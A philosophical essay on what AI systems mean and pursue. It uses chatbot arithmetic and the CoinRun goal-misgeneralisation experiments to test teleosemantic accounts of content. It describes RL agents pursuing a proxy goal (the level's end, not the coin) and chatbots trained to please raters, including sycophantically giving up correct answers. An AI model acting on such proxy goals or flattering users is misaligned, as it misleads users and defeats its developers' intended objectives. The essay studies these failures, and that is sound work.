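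*Machines of Meaning* (2024) approaches the paradox by arguing that people confuse a formal rule with the use of language it models, and that the norms for using a word depend on its meaning, not the other way round. This makes it easier to credit a machine with addition, since addition is an excellent model of how a good chatbot uses "+". But a function that differs from addition only where the chatbot goes wrong would be a more accurate model. If we prefer addition because it is simpler and more useful to us, we have chosen the rule for our own purposes, as Kowalenko suspected we would have to.

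### Which system keeps its use consistent

Coates would ask whether the model is disposed to keep its own use of "+" consistent. The answer depends on what we count as the model.

The trained network alone can do little to correct its errors. Its weights don't change in ordinary use, so if a user shows it in one conversation that it dropped a carry, it will be just as likely to drop one in the next. Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 neurons for sums, months and hours, which makes its answers agree across tasks. But if someone damaged those neurons, nothing in the network's ordinary operation would repair them, and the model would go wrong about both months and sums. The network is more like the machine that takes a vote among its adders than the one that alters a faulty adder. During training, a process outside the network changed the weights when the network's predictions were poor, but the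 developers ran that process and decided when to stop it.

A network with instructions can do more than the network alone. Suppose an operator tells the model to check every sum by subtraction. After finding two missed carries, it starts to write the carry above the next column and gets its later sums right. The speaker who forgot to carry did the same, and Coates would count this as regulating her first-order dispositions. But the model's improvement lasts only as long as the conversation, because it depends on the corrected sums in the text that the network is continuing, and a new conversation doesn't include that text.

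With tools, the pattern can last longer. If the system can save notes and read them in later conversations, it might record that it tends to drop carries and should use a calculator for long sums. It would then restore its habit in each new conversation without anyone's help. This system comes closest to passing Coates's test, but it depends mostly on a file and a calculator to stay consistent. A person also relies on notebooks and calculators, but she would still remember how to add if she lost them, and she can take her habits from one notebook to another.

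The software around a model can also make its answers less consistent. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* argues that models give in more readily when they run inside software that turns them into agents. Two systems built around the same network could then keep different answers after the same objection. If the answer a system kept determined what it meant by "+", the two systems could mean different things by it, and we could not say what the network meant on its own.

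We might still want to attribute the meaning to the network, since it is the part that stays the same when people replace the instructions and tools. But then we have to leave out the dispositions to check and regulate that Blackburn and Coates rely on, because so many of them exist only in the larger system. If we attribute the meaning to the larger system, we have to decide which part is at fault when the network works out 125 and an attached calculator without its carry wire displays 115. A disposition to remove the conflict doesn't determine this, just as it didn't for the control unit and its three adders.

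## An agent trained to reach a coin

A network that plays a video game uses no words and defers to nobody, so we can only use its training and behaviour to work out what its states are about. CoinRun is a simple game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether such networks can handle levels they weren't trained on. A character starts at the far left of each level, and a coin lies at the far right. Obstacles lie between them, some of them moving, and hitting one ends the level. The network is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

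Developers train the player, or agent, by reinforcement learning. The network receives an image of the screen and chooses a move. A training program adjusts the network's weights so that moves leading to reward become more likely.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin gave a reward of 10 and always lay against the wall at the right-hand end. They tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end, but generally ignored the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but seems to use them for a different goal.

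The agents still collect many coins. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. But a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lay in its path. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid obstacles. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, although the coin was in plain view behind the agent.

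Langosco and colleagues found that the problem became much less common when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

The 2 per cent result is surprising because those levels hardly affect the score. Suppose two agents survive every level. One always goes to the coin, while the other always runs right and runs into a moved coin 55.5 per cent of the time. In 100 levels, two of which have a moved coin, the first agent gets 100 coins and the second gets an average of 98 + 2 × 0.555, or about 99.1. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average score can produce the wrong goal if the levels that would reveal it are rare enough. It proposes minimising the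 agent's worst regret instead, where regret is the gap between its score and the best possible score. The rare levels then matter because the gap is largest there.

More recent work shows that the resulting goals can be consistent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes. They then offered each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs, most of which included a colour or shape absent from training. Nothing in training had rewarded a preference within such pairs. Yet when Brown and Young scored each object from an agent's choices in some pairs, the scores predicted which object it would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the others. Goals from a first stage of training also continued to influence agents after a second stage had rewarded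 a different object.

### Three goals with the same score

The state that guided the CoinRun agent could have been directed at the coin, at the end of the level or at whatever brings reward. To separate all three, we can imagine a further test where the coin gives no reward and a gem near the start gives a reward of 10.

| What the agent is after | Coin at the end, as in training | Coin in the middle | Coin in the middle, but only the gem pays |
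|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Runs right and scores 10 | Collects the coin and scores 10 | Collects the coin and scores 0 |
| The end of the level | Runs right and scores 10 | Runs past the coin and scores 0 | Runs past the coin and scores 0 |
| Whatever brings reward | Runs right and scores 10 | Collects the coin and scores 10 | Collects the gem and scores 10 |

The bottom row assumes that the agent can tell what earns reward. All three goals predict the same moves and score in training. An observer who watched only the training levels would see the agent collect coin after coin and naturally conclude that the coin was its goal. Watching another 100,000 levels of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake.

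Langosco and colleagues compare this to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer a goal from behaviour. If the same behaviour is the best way to achieve two goals, researchers can't tell which one the agent has until it meets a situation where the goals require different actions.

Armstrong and colleagues wrote a program to address this problem. It compared rewarded training scenes with unrewarded scenes from the new levels and produced two hypotheses about what the reward was for, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. The training data left both hypotheses open, so a person had to choose between them. After the person chose the coin hypothesis, further training on it raised the agent's success rate to 71.7 per cent.

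### What success and correction imply

According to Ramsey's principle, a belief is true under the conditions that would make actions based on it succeed. To apply it, we have to decide what the agent desires. If it desires the coin, running right succeeds when the coin is on the right, so the state that makes it run right is a belief that the coin is there. That belief becomes false when somebody moves the coin. If the agent desires to reach the end, the same state is a belief that the end is on the right, which is still true. If it desires reward, the state is a belief that reward is on the right, which also becomes false when somebody moves the coin.

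We could work out what the hiker believed about her flask because she used the water in several ways. The agent does only one thing with the coin, so we have no other uses to compare.

In Blackburn's version, we start from successes and look for what explains them. If we count getting the reward as success, the coin explains it better than the wall does, because the agent would have got no reward by running to a wall with no coin beside it. But the coin doesn't explain the agent's success if we count reaching the end as success. The theory therefore favours the coin only after we have decided what counts as success.

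The counterfactual error condition requires that the action fail and that the agent would then withdraw its judgement. Suppose the agent jumping against the wall was trying to get the coin. It has failed, but it doesn't turn round. Its weights are fixed during the test and it chooses each move from what is on the screen, so the failure doesn't change the network. By this condition, then, the agent has made no error, whichever goal we attribute to it.

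Resuming the training on levels with moved coins would probably teach the agent to collect them. If the game instead rewarded touching the wall, more training would strengthen the agent's habit of running to the end of the level. Either way, we would learn what the new training rewards but not what the agent was pursuing before, so this is another case of the conditional fallacy.

### What the training stabilised

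Teleosemantics, the approach behind Millikan's theory, bases the standard of success on the agent's past. On this view, a state's content depends on its function, and its function depends on which of its past effects explain why it exists now. A heart pumps blood and makes noise, but its function is to pump blood because that is what kept our ancestors alive.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, extends this approach to learning. He calls an outcome of a system's behaviour a task function if it meets two conditions:

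- The system produces the outcome robustly, in response to different inputs and in different circumstances.
- The outcome helped to stabilise the behaviour that produces it, or somebody designed the system to produce it. Stabilisation can come from natural selection, from learning or, in an organism, from the outcome's contribution to its survival.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) explains the idea with the example of a frog that snaps at any little black thing that flies past. This habit survived because most of those things were flies, or at least nutritious. The frog's task is therefore to catch food, and it fails if it catches a black pellet.

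Similarly, the coin agent's habit of running right persisted through training because it led to the coin. The agent was rewarded for touching the coin, and reaching the end of the level affected its weights only because the coin was there. So the agent's task was to get the coin, and it fails when it runs past one.

This seems the right result, but reward is harder to rule out than the wall. Reward changed the weights more directly than the coin did, and the agent would have learned to collect gems if the game had rewarded that instead. Shea can reply that we should describe the task in terms of the outcome in the world that led to the reward, just as we describe the frog's task in terms of food rather than a signal in its brain. But this reply doesn't always give one answer. Williams leaves open whether the frog's task concerns flies or nutritious objects.

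The robustness requirement causes trouble too. The agent reaches the end wherever the coin is, but reliably gets the coin only when the coin is at the end. If a task function must be robust outside the training conditions, getting the coin doesn't qualify. Reaching the end doesn't qualify either, because the game never rewarded it. It seems fairer to require robustness only in the conditions where the agent learned. Shea's clause about design doesn't settle which outcome is the task function, because the inventors of CoinRun wanted agents to collect coins, whereas Langosco and colleagues set up their version to show agents pursuing something else.

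Knowing the agent's task doesn't tell us what its internal states are about. On Shea's account, a state can represent something by correlating with it, if that correlation directly explains how the system performs its task. During training the coin was next to the end wall, so a state that correlated with the wall's position would also have correlated with the coin's. The correlation with the wall explains the agent's success only because the coin was there, while the correlation with the coin explains it directly. Shea's account therefore seems to imply that the state represented the coin's position, and misrepresented it once the coin was elsewhere. On this interpretation the agent had the right goal but was wrong about where the coin was, whereas Langosco and colleagues describe it as having a different goal.

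Their further experiments cast doubt on whether the agent had a state like this. The system they trained has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. These estimates guide the actor's learning. They were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

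Shea's account fits the critic well. Training adjusted the critic's estimates to match the reward that followed, so its task was to predict reward. If it gives a high estimate beside a wall with no coin, it has misrepresented the reward to come, even though it is responding to the wall. The actor may have no state that indicates the position of the wall or the coin, only a tendency to go right wherever the way is clear. A toy car that a child always points at the door can reach the door without representing it. If the actor is like that, its task is to get the coin, but it can't misrepresent the coin because it doesn't represent the coin at all.

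### The same agent with another past

Suppose a second laboratory trains an agent on the same levels, but rewards it for reaching the spot where the coin lies during training, whether or not a coin is there. If both laboratories start with the same weights and use the same random numbers, the rewards arrive at the same moments and the two trained agents are identical. When somebody moves the coin, both still run to the end of the level. On Shea's account, the first agent has failed at its task and the second has succeeded. They are like the faulty calculator and the classroom gadget, except that they differ in what caused their rewards rather than in what their makers intended.

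The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing Swampman, an exact physical copy of a human being. As Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Swampman has our internal organisation but lacks the history that traditional teleosemantics requires for content. The theory therefore seems to imply that he has no thoughts about anything, though he would talk and act just as we do. The equivalent for CoinRun would be a computer fault that happened to write the agent's exact weights to a disk.

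Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first. But according to Landau and Keren, he thinks Swampman can acquire them by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback. A Swampman who burned his hand on his first day would soon have some relevant history. The accidental copy of the agent would never have any, because its weights don't change, so it could run past a million coins without making a mistake. An ordinary copy of the trained agent is different, because its weights come from the original training.

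Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, says Millikan answers the objection by arguing that scientific kinds group things that are alike for a reason, and that real thinkers are alike because they share an evolutionary history. Swampman resembles them by chance, so he isn't an example of a thinker and can't show that thinkers don't need a history. Richmond agrees, but argues that Swampman can still illustrate how our explanations work. We imagine removing one feature and see whether an explanation is as good as before. If a can opener would work just as well in another colour, its colour doesn't help to explain how it opens cans.

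Applying this test to the accidental copy suggests that history doesn't explain the agent's moves. The weights and the image on the screen explain why the trained agent runs past the coin, and they explain equally well why the copy does. But Shea wants to explain successes rather than moves, and says in a reply to critics that task functions pick out which outputs count as successes. This answers the objection, but it makes content less useful than we might have hoped. The two laboratories' agents differ in what counts as success for them, and we could never detect this difference by watching them play.

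### Predicting text and pleasing a rater

Williams argues that training history also determines what counts as success for a language model. The first stage of training rewards only good predictions of text, so a probable continuation counts as success there whether or not it is true. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people hear about it. A model that still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would produce a false sentence but succeed at predicting what people write.

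The same reasoning applies to 57 + 68. The successful continuation is 125 in a textbook, but it may be 115 in a transcript of a pupil who forgets to carry. If it is, a model that writes 125 has predicted the text wrongly. Writing 115 there doesn't show that the model means the no-carry function by "+". If its only task is to predict text, "+" may not stand for any function.

In the later training on people's judgements, raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot's reward depends on that network's scores. Williams thinks this changes the model's task, because raters prefer some answers for being true or helpful. The truth of the answers then helps to explain which of the model's dispositions survive, and telling the truth can be part of what the model has to do to succeed.

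However, the reward depends directly on what the raters prefer, and only indirectly on what is true. Suppose a rater checks 100 sums. She approves 90 correct ones, but she sometimes forgets to carry, so she also approves five wrong ones and rejects five correct ones. Truth explains most of her approval, but her approval explains the training in all 100 cases. In the coin game, the agent was rewarded whenever it reached a coin and at no other time. Here truth and approval differ during the training itself, which is a reason to say that the task is to please the rater. If raters also liked being agreed with, a chatbot that gave up the answer 125 to agree with a user would have succeeded at that task.

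Some training doesn't use raters. Brown and Young mention reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program could check each sum and reward only correct answers. A model trained this way is more like the coin agent, and we have better reason to say that its task is to give the sum.

Many models go through several of these stages, so their history may give them more than one task. In Brown and Young's mazes, early goals survived later training, and a chatbot might similarly retain a tendency to predict likely text when it is supposed to be telling the truth. But the maze agents were small networks in a deliberately simple setting, and we can't tell from a tendency's persistence whether it still sets the standard for success.

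### Whether the account assumes what it should explain

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) argues that the main theories of representation can't explain how a system first comes to represent anything. Teleosemantics assigns content to states that already guide a system's behaviour in the right way. According to Wu, a system with such states is already organised to use representations, so the theory assumes what it needs to explain. Wu makes the same point about Shea, who requires a state to have a place in a suitable architecture.

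Every explanation has to stop somewhere, but Wu thinks this one stops in the wrong place. It is like explaining the first replicator by appealing to genetic replication.

Wu distinguishes this problem from the problem of what determines a state's content. The argument challenges Shea's right to assume that the coin agent's states have any content at all. Even if it works, it doesn't show that he gives them the wrong content.

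The coin agent provides a possible answer. Its weights start out random, and after enough training it can dodge obstacles and cross a level. We can describe each image, move, reward and weight change without saying that the agent represents anything. If it meets Shea's conditions at some point during training, we have explained how it came to do so without assuming that it represented something from the start.

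Wu would reply that we have only described a physical process, and still have to explain why its results count as representations. Wu also sets a stricter standard than Shea. A system must be able to misrepresent things, and its own organisation, not just an outside observer, must register this as a failure. The agent jumping against the wall doesn't meet this standard. The disagreement is partly about what a system has to do to count as representing, and we can't settle that by examining the training process.

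Wu's worry is more serious when success depends on raters' preferences than when it depends on reaching a coin. The game can detect contact with a coin without understanding anything, but a rater can prefer true answers only if she already understands them. Her preferences could explain why a chatbot has certain standards of success, but not how content arises in a world that has none.

### Further tests

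Moving the coin gave evidence against one goal, and the permeable wall against another. A mirror-image level, with the start on the right and the coin on the left, could show whether the agent goes right or goes away from the start. But the results for one agent may not hold for another. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape. Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape instead.

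We can also change the agent's internal states. When a state might correspond to either of two things, Williams suggests adjusting it to match each in turn more closely and seeing which change improves performance more. Researchers could use this method to test whether a language model relies on facts about capitals or on which words tend to occur together. These differ for Australia, which people often mention together with Sydney although its capital is Canberra.

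Williams discusses an experiment that comes close to this. Pushing a model's internal states away from those associated with a city's true location made the model worse at naming the city's country. But the researchers didn't test the rival explanation based on word patterns. They also scored the answers for truth, even though the models had been trained only to predict text.

Researchers could look for internal states of the agent that vary with the position of the coin or the wall, and alter them one at a time in levels where the coin is far from the wall. If changing the wall state affected the agent's moves but changing the coin state did not, we would know that the wall state guided them. We would still have to decide whether to score the agent by the coins it collected or by how far it ran.

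Some rivals would survive any of these tests. No experiment on the two laboratories' agents could show which one had the task of getting the coin, since they are identical. It would also be hard to test whether an agent that collects coins everywhere is after coins or reward. We could stop rewarding the agent for coins, but with fixed weights it would carry on as before, and if we let it learn from the change, we might give it a new goal. An agent that always moves right in our tests might turn back in levels too long for any computer to run.
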